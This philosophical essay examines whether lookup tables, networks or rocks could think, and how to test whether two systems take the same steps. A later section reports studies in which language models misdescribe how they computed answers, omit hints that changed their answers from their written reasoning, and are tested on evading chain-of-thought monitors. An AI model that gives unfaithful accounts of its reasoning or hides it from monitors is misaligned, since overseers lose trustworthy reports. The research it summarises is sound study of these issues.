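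Shieber accepted that Block was right in principle, but asked whether a conversation could reveal that a machine had avoided the explosion. Each additional bit in a conversation doubles the number of conversations the table must cover, so a store of N bits can cover conversations of only about log₂ N bits. Shieber estimated that the universe could store at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, assuming one bit in each of the smallest regions that quantum theory allows, and rounded this up to 10²⁰⁰. A store of that size covers about 670 bits. At one bit per character of English, this is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit would be about 800 words.

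A machine might pass one test by luck, so Shieber combined this limit with a sampling argument. If a machine can handle less than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it replies sensibly in at least three-quarters of k randomly chosen tests is below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000 tests.

*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) takes into account the time that signals need to travel. A table that fills the universe could pass for about 37 seconds if the machine could read it instantly, but light would need billions of years to cross it. If each answer must arrive during the test, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit of storage per cubic centimetre would run out of replies in less than 6 seconds. Shieber concludes that the memorizing machine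 is not a valid objection to the Turing test.

He is right if the test is meant as evidence about real machines. Similar reasoning applies to arithmetic. A table of the products of all pairs of 20-digit numbers would have about 10⁴⁰ rows, while instructions for long multiplication fit on a page, so anyone who correctly multiplies pairs chosen at random must be using some procedure rather than a table. But this reasoning uses behaviour and physics to infer what happens inside, which would be pointless if the inside didn't matter. Shieber's calculations therefore support the test as evidence, but not the definition that Block attacked. They also rule out only machines that rely on memorizing every conversation. Many other procedures would fit in the available space, and some of them might also lack whatever thinking requires.

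### Could a mind be compiled into the table?

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, imagined an even larger table than Block's. He allowed up to 85 words in each remark, mostly from a vocabulary of 10,000, and found more than 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks per turn. But he questioned whether such a table would be trivial, starting with where it would come from.

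McDermott argued that if actors imagined and recorded every reply, the judge would in effect be talking to the actors after a delay. He imagined a troupe that prepares replies to every possible next remark, then to every pair of remarks, and so on until it has recorded the whole tree of possible conversations before the test begins. He saw no stage in this progression at which the judge stops talking to the actors. He therefore disqualified any table made this way and proposed a different origin for the table.

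Suppose someone writes a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving aside whether it has conscious experience. The program runs in a loop, reading a remark, updating its beliefs and replying. Compilers, the programs that prepare code for a machine to run, sometimes speed up a loop by writing out several rounds one after another. An hour-long conversation allows only finitely many rounds, and the judge can type only finitely many remarks in each. A compiler with unlimited space could therefore turn the whole program into a tree of instructions of the form "if the judge types this, reply with that". The final version is Block's table, and nobody had to think up its replies. McDermott argued that if the original program has beliefs, there is no plausible point in this series of changes where it loses them.

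As in the counter game, a series with no sharp break can still end somewhere different from where it began. Compilers preserve meaning only in the programmer's sense that the new code gives the same outputs as the old. Writing out the rounds of a loop need not remove any reasoning, because the computer still carries out the steps in each round. But to produce a table, the compiler must work out every reply in advance and store it in place of the steps. Someone who thinks reasoning has to happen when the question arrives can say that this change removes it.

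McDermott was right to question one source of our intuitions about the table. He thought that the table as a whole should be compared with a person, but we picture a clerk who reads off square roots without knowing what a square root is. The clerk corresponds only to the small program that searches the table. The systems reply makes the same point about the man in Searle's room.

He also argued that we can say what it is for the table to remember something, since each of Aunt Bertha's beliefs would correspond to a vast but finite set of positions in the tree. But suppose the judge says his name is Pradeep. An ordinary program could store the name in one place, and changing it there would change every later answer that uses it. In the table, every way of giving the name at every point in every conversation leads to a different position, so there is no single part that someone could change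 to correct the name in all those conversations. The table and the original program therefore differ in the causal relations among their parts, and McDermott's argument gives no reason to ignore this difference.

His doubts about the boundary are more convincing when the table is made smaller. A programmer could merge branches that differ only in the judge's name by storing the name separately and inserting it where needed. Block had suggested that tricks might reduce the memory needed without making the machine smarter. McDermott replied that a short list of tricks would not be enough, and that making the table much smaller would require serious research on how to represent knowledge and follow a topic. A table with enough of these improvements is an ordinary program, and nobody has said which improvement would make it intelligent.

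### Is the fault in what it says?

Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agreed with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributed this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its processing. He argued that the example supports a form of behaviourism. Following Wittgenstein, he held that, as far as psychology is concerned, internal processes may be chaotic.

Defending this view requires finding a fault in the machine's replies. The machine can't discuss events that happened after its programmers finished, and it has no replies left once the hour is over. The tree version also gives exactly the same replies whenever a judge repeats the same remarks in a new test, so judges who compared notes might expose it. Block replied to the first two objections that an intelligent castaway would not know the news either, and that no person could pass a test that lasted 500 years.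 A person who lost all memory of each hour might repeat herself too, and we would not deny that she had been thinking.

A behaviourist could insist that intelligence requires the ability to continue a conversation indefinitely under ideal conditions. Block replied that describing those conditions means saying which parts of a mind get more memory and which interruptions don't count. The behaviourist would then be describing internal mechanisms after all. Ben-Yami's position is therefore plausible only if the table's conversation has some defect that no thinking speaker's conversation has.

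### Language models and stored answers

The size calculation rules out the literal version of some critics' claim that language models are little more than lookup tables with some randomness added. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. By Shieber's measure, a pure memorizer with that much storage could cover every possible conversation only up to a length of about 44 bits, or nine words.

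Any model with fixed weights and a maximum input length is still input-output equivalent to some table, which pairs every input with the model's output or with the probabilities of its possible outputs. That doesn't make the model a table, because the counter player that searches is also equivalent to a table and isn't one.

A more plausible suspicion is that models store many pieces of text and answer by retrieving and blending those nearest the prompt. A prompt that appears nowhere in the training text has no stored entry, so the model must have some way of connecting it to the text it has stored. That could be a shallow rule about similar wording or something closer to how people work out an answer.

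In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that memorization and lookup do not explain the models' behaviour in some important cases, and that this behaviour depends on representations. He lists four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables behaviour that withstands small changes in circumstances, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone uses it to find their way, but not when someone uses it to soak up spilled milk.

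These conditions also help explain what Block's table lacks. Yetman, borrowing an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, says that a squirrel's representations of a bird feeder and its surroundings give us one explanation of how it reaches the feeder in many different circumstances. Without them, we would need a separate explanation for each circumstance, as we do for each position in the table. Yetman's argument counts against the lookup view, but he leaves open whether a model with representations has beliefs or understands anything.

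### Substitution in the science of consciousness

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues criticized theories that tie consciousness to causal structure, using an argument that replaces a whole network. Their main target was integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by how unified a system's causal structure is. Under this theory, a recurrent network can have integrated information, but a feedforward network has none.

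A recurrent network with a single unit is enough to show how the replacement works. At each step the unit halves its previous value, adds the new input and changes any negative result to zero. Writing f for that last operation, three steps give

h₁ = f(0.5h₀ + x₁)
h₂ = f(0.5h₁ + x₂)
h₃ = f(0.5h₂ + x₃).

If h₀ is 0 and the inputs are 4, 2 and 6, the unit's values are 4, 4 and 8. An engineer can build a feedforward network with three units in a row, each carrying out one line and passing its result to the next. This network also produces 4, 4 and 8, but no signal returns to a unit that has already acted. A fourth input would require a fourth unit, so the feedforward network matches the recurrent one only up to a fixed number of steps.

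The two networks give the same outputs, and therefore the same reports if the outputs are reports, but integrated information theory treats them differently. Erik Hoel's *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* describes the argument as relying on a theorem that feedforward networks can approximate the functions of other networks. Such an approximation only has to match the outputs, whereas the three-unit network also repeats every intermediate calculation.

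Johannes Kleiner and Hoel extended the argument into a dilemma for theories of consciousness in general. A theory predicts what a system experiences from its internal workings, while experimenters infer what it experiences from its reports and other behaviour. Suppose they replace the system with one that works differently but behaves identically. The inferences stay the same, so if the theory's predictions change, the two no longer match, and Kleiner and Hoel count the theory as falsified. If no such replacement could change the predictions, they depend only on behaviour and can't conflict with the inferences. The theory is then trivial, because no experiment could count against it.

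Hoel applies the dilemma to computational theories by using the shortest program that computes a given function. A theory that treats this program differently from the original is falsified, and one that always treats them alike depends only on the function. He then argues that language models are especially vulnerable to the dilemma because they don't continue learning once they are in use, which makes them much more like lookup tables and other systems with the same outputs than brains are. He concludes that because no testable and non-trivial theory could count those substitutes as conscious, none could count the models as conscious either. In his view, human brains avoid this conclusion because they never stop learning.

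A functionalist can reply that the inferences should change if we discover that a speaker's reports come from Block's table, because we then have good reason to stop treating those reports as evidence of experience. The inference then changes along with the prediction, and the mismatch disappears. Hoel keeps the inferences fixed because he wants evidence that doesn't favour any theory in advance. That requirement is difficult for the functionalist, who must say which mechanisms make reports untrustworthy without assuming the theory under test. But Hoel's fixed inferences aren't neutral either, because they require us to trust identical reports equally whatever produced them, and Block's example gives us reason to doubt that we should.

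Hoel also has to assume that a testable theory covers every conscious system. Without that assumption, language models could be conscious even if no testable theory could count them as conscious. Block's table also poses a problem for Hoel's exemption for learning. It selects each reply based on the whole conversation so far, so it could reproduce anything a person appeared to learn during the hour. A defender of the exemption has to explain why the table is not an acceptable substitute for someone who learns.

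### Substitution when the subject is planning

The dilemma depends on experimenters being able to observe only behaviour. This is a reasonable description of research on experience, but researchers can investigate planning more directly. If planning requires a system to form possible plans and evaluate their consequences, researchers can look for these steps inside the system and interfere with them to see whether its choices change.

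Replacing the searching counter player with the 21-row table keeps the moves the same but changes the evidence about planning, because anyone who inspects the table will find stored moves and no comparison of alternatives. The claim that one player plans and the other doesn't therefore still holds after the substitution. The claim isn't trivial either, because inspection might have shown that the supposed searcher was using a table. The second half of the dilemma applies only to someone who defines planning as making good moves.

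A lookup table and an unrolled network are both input-output equivalent to the systems they replace, but only the unrolled network keeps the original's steps. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied runs its three layers three times, and an engineer could unroll it into nine layers in a row. If the original compared possible plans during those runs, the unrolled version would make the same comparisons in the same order. It would still search, unless someone could show that search requires signals to return to the same units.

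Whether a system understands depends on how understanding is defined. If it is the ability to use knowledge appropriately in many tasks, a large enough table understands, and most people would see that as an objection to the definition. If understanding requires representations that meet Yetman's conditions, researchers can look for them inside the system, as they can with planning. If it requires conscious experience, researchers must again rely on reports, and Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma applies to understanding too.

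## The 1970s to 2026: testing whether two reasoners take the same steps

To find out whether a network searches, researchers can look inside it for the steps. Psychologists studying human reasoning in the 1970s had to infer the steps from answers, mistakes and response times. They disagreed about whether such evidence could ever single out one account of the steps. The tests they argued about are also useful for studying language models.

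### How one representation can mimic another

The disagreement was about mental imagery. People can picture a tilted letter R and turn it upright in their minds. Some theorists, among them Allan Paivio and Stephen Kosslyn, thought people do this with a special visual code, something like a picture. Others, including Pylyshyn, thought people use abstract statements, for example that a straight line meets a curve at a certain point. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not show which view was right.

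His proof treats a mental process as three operations. E turns a stimulus S into an internal representation, T transforms that representation, and D turns the result into a response. Suppose the representations are pictures, and a function f pairs each picture with exactly one description. We can then build a rival model that uses only descriptions, written here as J:

E′(S) = f(E(S))
T′(J) = f(T(f⁻¹(J)))
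D′(J) = D(f⁻¹(J))

If T turns picture I₁ into picture I₂, then T′ turns the description of I₁ into the description of I₂. The two models go through matching states in the same order and give the same response. They also take the same time, provided the rival can convert between formats quickly enough. Anderson thought he could assume this because nobody knew enough about the brain to rule it out.

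Anderson applied the proof to an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, who showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or a mirror image. People took longer when the letter was further from upright. In the picture model, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty squares and turns it in small steps. In the description model, it holds a list of line segments and one number for the angle of the whole letter, which it reduces in small steps. If each step covers 10 degrees, a letter tilted by 120 degrees takes 12 steps in both models. Anderson thought that changing a number slowly was no more arbitrary than turning a picture slowly.

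The rival satisfies Putnam's condition for functional isomorphism, since T′(f(I)) = f(T(I)) for every picture I. A functionalist could therefore say that both models reason in the same way and that the choice between pictures and descriptions is an implementation detail. Anderson was sympathetic to this view. But if the rival actually converts each description into a grid, turns the grid and converts it back, it performs three operations where the original performs one. The models are then isomorphic only if all three operations are counted as a single step.

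Anderson allowed that other evidence might show that people use two codes. Some of Cooper's results suggested that complex shapes take no longer to match than simple ones, while complex verbal material does take longer. A model with one code for both could reproduce this difference only by processing words more slowly than it was able to, which he called "outrageously inefficient". But he doubted that such results would ever show that one of the codes is pictorial.

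Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions. He rejected the assumption that an invertible function relates the states of rival theories, and denied that a description model deserves equal credit merely because it can account for the data that supported images. The second objection seems right when someone builds the rival from the original after the results are in, because those results could not have contradicted it. Anderson's more modest claim still holds, that an experiment can test a representation only together with the processes that use it.

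### Marr's levels and strong equivalence

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels of describing a computing system, which gave researchers a way to specify how two systems are the same. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (Piccinini, 2025) illustrates the levels with multiplication. The computational level is what the system computes, here the product of two numbers. The algorithmic level is how it computes this, for example by adding partial products, so that 12 × 13 becomes 120 + 36. The implementation level is the physical device, such as a microchip. A machine that adds 12 thirteen times matches one that uses partial products only at the computational level.

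Piccinini argues that Marr left out a level between algorithm and implementation. An algorithm needs an architecture, meaning organized components that can store the representations and carry out the basic operations. Marr had included this level in a 1976 paper with Tomaso Poggio, who told Piccinini that Marr later dropped it to keep the framework simple. The omission matters for strong equivalence because two systems run the same algorithm in Pylyshyn's sense only if they also share the basic operations. *Strong, Weak, and Functional Equivalence in Machine Simulation* (Rosenberg and Mackintosh, 1974) discussed these terms before Pylyshyn's work on them.

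Pylyshyn thought psychologists could test for strong equivalence, and that Anderson had overlooked how they use response times. In *Rules and Representations*, Pylyshyn (1988) compares two theories that predict the same response times. One calculates each time from an equation, while in the other the time reflects the number of operations performed. Psychologists would prefer the second, because they treat response time as a sign of how much processing took place, not as one more output to reproduce.

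The counter game shows why. If Player A does not remember positions, it follows 274 lines of play from a pile of 10 and 121,415 from a pile of 20, so it should take about 440 times as long with the larger pile. The table and the division formula should take about the same time for either pile. Adding a column of waiting times copied from A could disguise the table. But if the rules change to let players take up to four counters, A's count for a pile of 10 rises to 401 without further assumptions, while the table needs a new column of times.

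Errors provide a second test. Many children who are learning subtraction answer 46 when asked for 52 − 18, because they take the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top. A child who guessed or miscounted would produce other wrong answers, so the 46 is evidence of a particular faulty procedure. A model that gets the same problems right as these children but makes different mistakes probably works differently from them.

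Pylyshyn's third test is whether instructions, beliefs or goals can change the pattern. If they can, the pattern depends on what people know and are trying to do, not on the fixed architecture. Kosslyn found that people who imagine moving across a memorized map take longer to reach more distant places, and he took this as evidence of a picture-like medium. Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon gave people tasks that used the same map but did not require them to imagine travelling across it, and the effect of distance disappeared. The delays in Kosslyn's experiment may therefore reflect what people know about travelling. The same doubt applies to both of Anderson's models of letter rotation, since neither a grid nor a list of statements has to change in small steps.

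Even with these tests, researchers have to decide how much detail a theory is meant to capture. Pylyshyn gives the example of condensing a theory's 40 rules to 30 without changing its predictions about behaviour. If the theory is meant only to describe regularities, the two versions are equally good, but if each rule is supposed to correspond to something inside the person, they describe people with different internal workings. A system can also conform to a rule without storing it. The visual system works as if it assumed that light usually comes from above, but few think it consults a statement to that effect, as Sherlock Holmes consults his beliefs about a suspect.

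The tests can rule out many rival models, but a theorist can usually save one by adding assumptions. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that evidence justifies choosing among competing computational models only if the states in those models correlate with types of brain state. On that view, psychologists need neuroscientists' help to make the choice.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma for networks

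In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Pylyshyn used the distinction between algorithm and implementation against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. Their paper, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, starts from what they called systematicity, the fact that people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if the mind is a symbol system, because such a system builds both thoughts from the same parts by the same rule.

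They argued that a network either has such parts and rules or lacks them. If it lacks them, being a network doesn't explain why the two abilities go together, since one could train a network with only one of them. If it has them, it merely implements a symbol system, and psychologists could ignore the network much as someone writing a spreadsheet program can ignore the transistors.

Paul Smolensky replied that networks can represent structure without storing separate symbols. In a very small version of his scheme, John is (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1). The role of lover is (0.6, 0.8) and the role of beloved is (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying each person's numbers by those of their role, and adding the results, gives four numbers for each thought:

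John loves Mary: 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, −0.6
Mary loves John: 0.8, −0.6, 0.6, 0.8

To find the lover, we multiply the first number by 0.6 and the second by 0.8 and add the products, then do the same with the last two numbers. The first thought gives 1 and 0, the code for John, and the second gives 0 and 1, the code for Mary. In larger versions, each person's code is also spread over many units, so no single unit stands for John.

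Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that the code for a thought does not contain the code for John in the way that a sentence contains a word, so John's code cannot cause anything by itself. They added that a network need not use this scheme. The first objection is weaker, because a network can compute who the lover is without storing the name separately. But a symbol system need not be systematic either, since a programmer could give it a rule that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Both sides have to explain why the mind has the systematic arrangement.

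Later work has made the second half of the dilemma look less damaging. In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) accept that a language model might implement the structures that linguists describe, but argue that "not all implementation is 'mere'". They compare psychologists to people trying to learn the rules of chess by watching games. The rules do not depend on what the pieces are made of, but the identical shape of the pieces in the front row is a good clue that they move alike. Similarly, studying a network might show which operations on sentence structure are needed, and whether a system can learn them from examples.

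McGrath and Russin also argue that the dilemma uses "implement" in two senses. In the strict sense, a device implements a system only if it follows a complete specification, so it can teach us nothing new about the rules. But psychologists have no complete specification of human thought. When they say that a network implements compositional structure, for example, they use the word in a looser sense, and the network could still teach us something new. Fodor and Pylyshyn needed the loose sense to classify networks as implementations and the strict sense to dismiss them.

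Piccinini questions an assumption behind the second half, that human thought runs on a classical symbol system. He argues that what is known about neurons rules this out, because they do not encode information in digital symbols. He accepts, though, that some neural representations share part of the structure of natural language. If he is right, a network that implemented a classical system perfectly would still not be strongly equivalent to a human reasoner.

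The word "merely" also has little to do with whether the network reasons. If reasoning is a procedure on symbols, as Fodor and Pylyshyn held, then a network that carries out that procedure reasons. The second half of the dilemma denies only that the network gives psychologists a new theory of reasoning.

Systematic behaviour is also easier to obtain from networks than it was in 1988. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in 2023 that a network trained on many small artificial languages could combine new words by new rules about as well as people did, and that it made some of the same errors. The training data included errors of the kinds people make, so the resemblance shows that the network can learn people's mistakes but is weaker evidence about why people make them. The shared errors would be good evidence of a shared procedure if they had arisen without such training.

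### From a match to a mechanism

Networks that match human behaviour or brain activity tempt researchers to conclude that they work as people do. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, set out this inference formally. Let P be "the model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity" and Q be "the model does what people do". Here Q concerns the mechanism as well as the results. The inference is then:

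1. If P, then Q.
2. P.
3. Therefore Q.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is false, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Researchers can reasonably believe the reverse, that a model which does what people do will correlate with data about people. But inferring from such a correlation that the model does what people do is a logical mistake, called affirming the consequent.

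Guest and Martin illustrate it with two mantelpiece clocks that look alike and show the same time, but one contains clockwork and the other a microchip. Opening one clock would not show how the other works.

They also point out that researchers use the first premise inconsistently. It implies that a model that does not do what people do will not correlate with human data. Image classifiers have labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change to the pixels that no person can see. Researchers who met such failures usually concluded that the classifier needed different training or an extra component, not that it had never matched people. They therefore treated successes as evidence of a shared mechanism but hardly counted failures against it.

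Science rarely relies on deductive proof, so a defender can say that a match makes a shared mechanism more probable. How much more depends on how often systems with other mechanisms would match:

odds of same mechanism after a match = odds before × (probability of a match if same ÷ probability of a match if different)

Suppose two systems' answers would match with probability 0.95 if their mechanisms are the same and 0.9 if they differ, because almost any competent system would give the right answers. A match then multiplies the odds that the mechanisms are the same by only about 1.06. If the second probability were 0.05, a match would multiply the odds by 19. Pylyshyn's tests are attempts to lower this second probability. They cannot lower it for every alternative, because a mimic built for the purpose, such as Anderson's rival, passes whenever the original does. The only argument against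 such a mimic is that it was improbable to begin with.

*Modern Alchemy*, by Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, argues that matching brain activity does not solve this problem for anyone who thinks the mind is a computer. It contrasts two cases of reverse engineering. European potters who tried to copy Chinese porcelain could compare samples property by property, and each further match in whiteness or translucency was a reason to think they had found the recipe. Engineers in the Soviet bloc who copied IBM's System/360 computers in the late 1960s wanted machines that ran the same programs with the same results. Their ES-1040 was a successful copy even though it combined features that no single IBM model had.

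Guest and colleagues argue that a correlation is little help in judging whether two computers are equivalent. Two identical laptops can have different contents in memory because their owners are doing different things, while a laptop and a single-board computer can show the same film. They conclude that correlations are "utterly misleading" if the mind is a computer. That is too strong as a general rule. The laptop comparison is misleading because the two machines were doing different tasks. If two machines ran the same search program on the same position, some state in each would have to change whenever the program rejected a move. Finding both states would be evidence about the algorithm, especially if interfering with them changed the choice of move. But a correlation between overall patterns of activity does not identify such states.

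### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can examine the mechanism of a trained language model directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=", using a more readable network that imitates the model's parts.

They found two sets of pathways working at the same time. One estimated that the answer was in the low nineties. The other found the last digit, using a stored association between adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 and getting a sum that ends in 5. The model combined the two to produce 95. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, because only one of any ten consecutive whole numbers ends in 5.

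When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the textbook method, not the one the researchers found when they traced the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to add through adjustments to its weights that no text described.

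For sums that both get right, the model and a child who carries the 1 are input-output equivalent. They are not strongly equivalent, because the child has to finish the units before the tens and the model works on both together. Errors might reveal this difference from the outside, but both methods can produce the same wrong answer. A child who forgets to carry answers 85 instead of 95, and so would the model if its estimate were too low. But forgetting to carry always makes the answer too small, and only in sums that require a carry, whereas a poor estimate could make the answer too small or too large in any sum.

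The model's method can arguably still be called reasoning even though part of it is a table. The table is small, since covering all pairs of last digits takes 100 entries, compared with 10,000 for all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. People also memorize single-digit sums. The researchers found that the model used the same table entry outside addition problems, such as when it had to predict the year of a journal volume from its number. The entry therefore had a general use, unlike a row in Block's table, which applies to one conversation.

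Cognitive psychologists have long collected verbal reports as evidence of intermediate steps. In the addition study, the model's answer was correct but its report of its steps was wrong. This does not show that the model failed to calculate, because people also misdescribe how they reach conclusions, and we judge their arithmetic by other evidence.

### Replacing the written steps

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this text can help produce the answer, because the model's earlier words are part of the input for each new word. Researchers can therefore treat the written reasoning as a component and replace it.

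In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) tested whether an earlier language model's answers to multiple-choice questions depended on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with a row of dots. If the answer stays the same after such changes, the model probably did not depend on what the text said. On some tasks, the model often changed its answer when the reasoning changed, and on others it mostly ignored the text. Rewording had little effect on accuracy, and the dots did not improve it.

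Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, then showed that a network can learn to use dots produced before its answer to help solve a problem. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on a puzzle that asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero, counting only the last digit of each sum. A list of 12 items, each made of three digits, contains 220 possible groups of three. Networks that produced a row of dots before answering were right on essentially every problem, compared with about 66 per cent for networks that had to answer immediately.

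The dots carry no information, but the network computes at each one, so more dots let it check more combinations in parallel. Networks learned to use the dots only when their training also included written solutions whose steps did not depend on one another. Dots help with problems that divide into parallel parts, but not with long chains in which each step needs the one before. Those chains require carrying a result back to the first layer for further work. A dot can't do this as a written word can, because it is the same whatever the network has found.

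This experiment shows that a network can do useful computation while the text it produces is meaningless. The networks were tiny, and the researchers had trained them to use the dots, so the result does not show that ordinary written reasoning is meaningless.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam, Gundawar and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct reasoning in training examples with irrelevant reasoning. They trained transformers with about half a billion parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. One network learned from examples that contained a maze, the steps the search program A\* took to solve it, and the correct path. A second network learned from examples that kept the maze and its correct path but used the steps from a different maze. A control network learned from mazes and paths alone.

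On new mazes of the kind used in training, the network trained on correct records found a valid path about 50 per cent of the time, the one trained on irrelevant records about 52 per cent, and the control less than 10 per cent. On one unfamiliar kind of maze, the network trained on irrelevant records succeeded about 26 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for the one trained on correct records.

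The improvement over the control therefore did not depend on the records being about the right maze. This is strong evidence against reading such a record as an account of how the network found its path. It is weaker evidence about whether the network reasoned, since the network may have used the extra positions for hidden computation, as Pfau's networks used their dots. The researchers also trained two networks on different records instead of swapping the records inside one trained network, as strict component replacement would require. Each network could have learned its own way of using its records, so the one trained on correct records might still have relied on their content.

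In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2025) came close to applying Pylyshyn's test of response times. A transformer does the same amount of work for each word it produces, so the length of its written reasoning is its closest equivalent to a response time. They trained networks on records of A\* searches, then compared the length of each record the networks wrote with the number of steps A\* would have needed. On grids with no walls, where hardly any search is necessary, the networks often wrote very long records. On unfamiliar problems, the length of the record was only loosely related to the number of steps A\* needed. A network running A\* would have shown a close relation, so these networks had learned to produce records that looked like A\* without learning its procedure.

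Large commercial models also leave things out of their written reasoning. Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and picked out the cases where the hint changed the answer. The researchers therefore knew one cause of the answer in each case, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. However, using a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is A" takes almost no work, so the model had no need to write about it.

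*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner, Elson and colleagues, 2025) made the hints harder, so that a model had to calculate before using them. The models then generally wrote the calculation out. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the problem takes more successive steps than the model can complete without writing them out.

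## 1988 to 1996: which replacements preserve a mind's organization

Pylyshyn's tests for strong equivalence assume there is a fact about which procedure a system carries out. In 1988 Putnam, by then a critic of the functionalism he had helped to found, argued that such facts can't distinguish one system from another because every system carries out every procedure. An appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* gives a proof that any ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every program of a certain simple kind. If having a mind only required implementing the right program, the rock would have one. The replacement argument would also become trivial, since anything would count as functionally equivalent to a person's brain.

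### A rock as a traffic light

Putnam's programs are finite-state automata without inputs, each of which is a list of states together with the state that must follow each one. Take the controller of a traffic light that goes from green to amber, from amber to red, and from red back to green. Now consider a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity constantly disturb it, so Putnam assumed that its exact physical condition is never the same twice. Let s₁ be the range of conditions it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the range in the second, and so on up to s₇. We can then define three broader states:

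green = s₁ or s₄ or s₇
amber = s₂ or s₅
red = s₃ or s₆

During these seven minutes the rock was green, amber, red, green, amber, red and green, following the controller's table. The method works for any such automaton and any object whose condition doesn't repeat, because we choose the definitions after the run to fit the sequence.

Searle made a similar but less detailed claim in 1990. He said that, under the right interpretation, the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar. He later wrote that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics" (quoted in Shagrir 2006, *Why we view the brain as a computer*). On this view, observers assign computations to physical objects rather than discover them there.

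In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) questioned what it means to say that one state must follow another. He avoided the objection that "s₁ or s₄ or s₇" is not a real state of the rock, because he saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would support it.

### Transitions that did not happen

A real controller always turns the light from green to amber, however the light became green. The rock's history shows only that amber followed green twice. If the sun had come out at 12:01, the rock might have entered a condition our definitions don't cover.

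A table can also include states that a particular run never reaches. Suppose the controller has a fourth state, flashing, which leads to red. The rock has no state that corresponds to flashing, because we used all seven minutes to define the other three. Putnam's method reproduces one run of the program, called a trace, and leaves out the rest of the table. Chalmers therefore required a mapping that covers every formal state. For every transition in the table, a physical state that maps to the first formal state must reliably cause one that maps to the second, even if the transition never occurs.

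He then found a way around his requirement. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Radioactive decay might serve as the clock and a scratch as the dial. With the dial at 1, successive clock states stand for green, amber, red, green and so on, and with the dial at 2, they stand for flashing, red, green, amber and so on. Every transition in the table now holds, including the one from flashing to red. So any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton of this kind.

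Chalmers concluded that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. Their states follow one another in sequences that never branch, like the events on a videotape of someone's life, whereas a person would have reacted differently if the world had been different.

Adding inputs allows branching but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one machine outputs zero whatever number it receives, while another does a long calculation to check whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. If we add a dial and a complete record of past inputs to the simple machine, we can label each possible record with the state the prime-tester would be in after those inputs. The simple machine then implements the prime-tester's table without ever testing whether a number is prime.

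Player B from the counter game could implement Player A's table by the same method. B would need a delay that makes it answer when A does, a dial, and a log of every pile it has seen and every moment that has passed. Each state of the log would then correspond to a stage in A's search. Putnam had argued that functionalism would turn into behaviourism if any system with the right inputs and outputs had the right organization. The repaired definition hardly helps, because two people who behave alike would still count as having the same organization if each carried a video camera and a dial.

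### Separate parts

A's search tracks several things, including the pile, the move it is trying and the results it has found, and updates each using the others. B's log has no parts that interact in this way. The definitions so far could not capture this difference because they gave each overall state a single label.

Chalmers replaced the label with a list of values, one for each part of the system, and added rules that determine each part's next value from the current values and inputs. He called this a combinatorial-state automaton. A physical system implements one only if each item in the list corresponds to a separate region of the system and the rules hold for every combination of values.

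This condition is demanding even for three parts that can each be on or off. They have 2³ = 8 overall states, and the rules assign each state one of eight possible successors. If a device's transitions were random, the chance that all eight matched the rules would be 1 in 8⁸, or about 1 in 17 million. A critic trying to find the automaton in the device may choose which part plays which role, and which value of each part counts as "on". That allows 48 pairings, so the chance that any of them works is still at most about 1 in 350,000.

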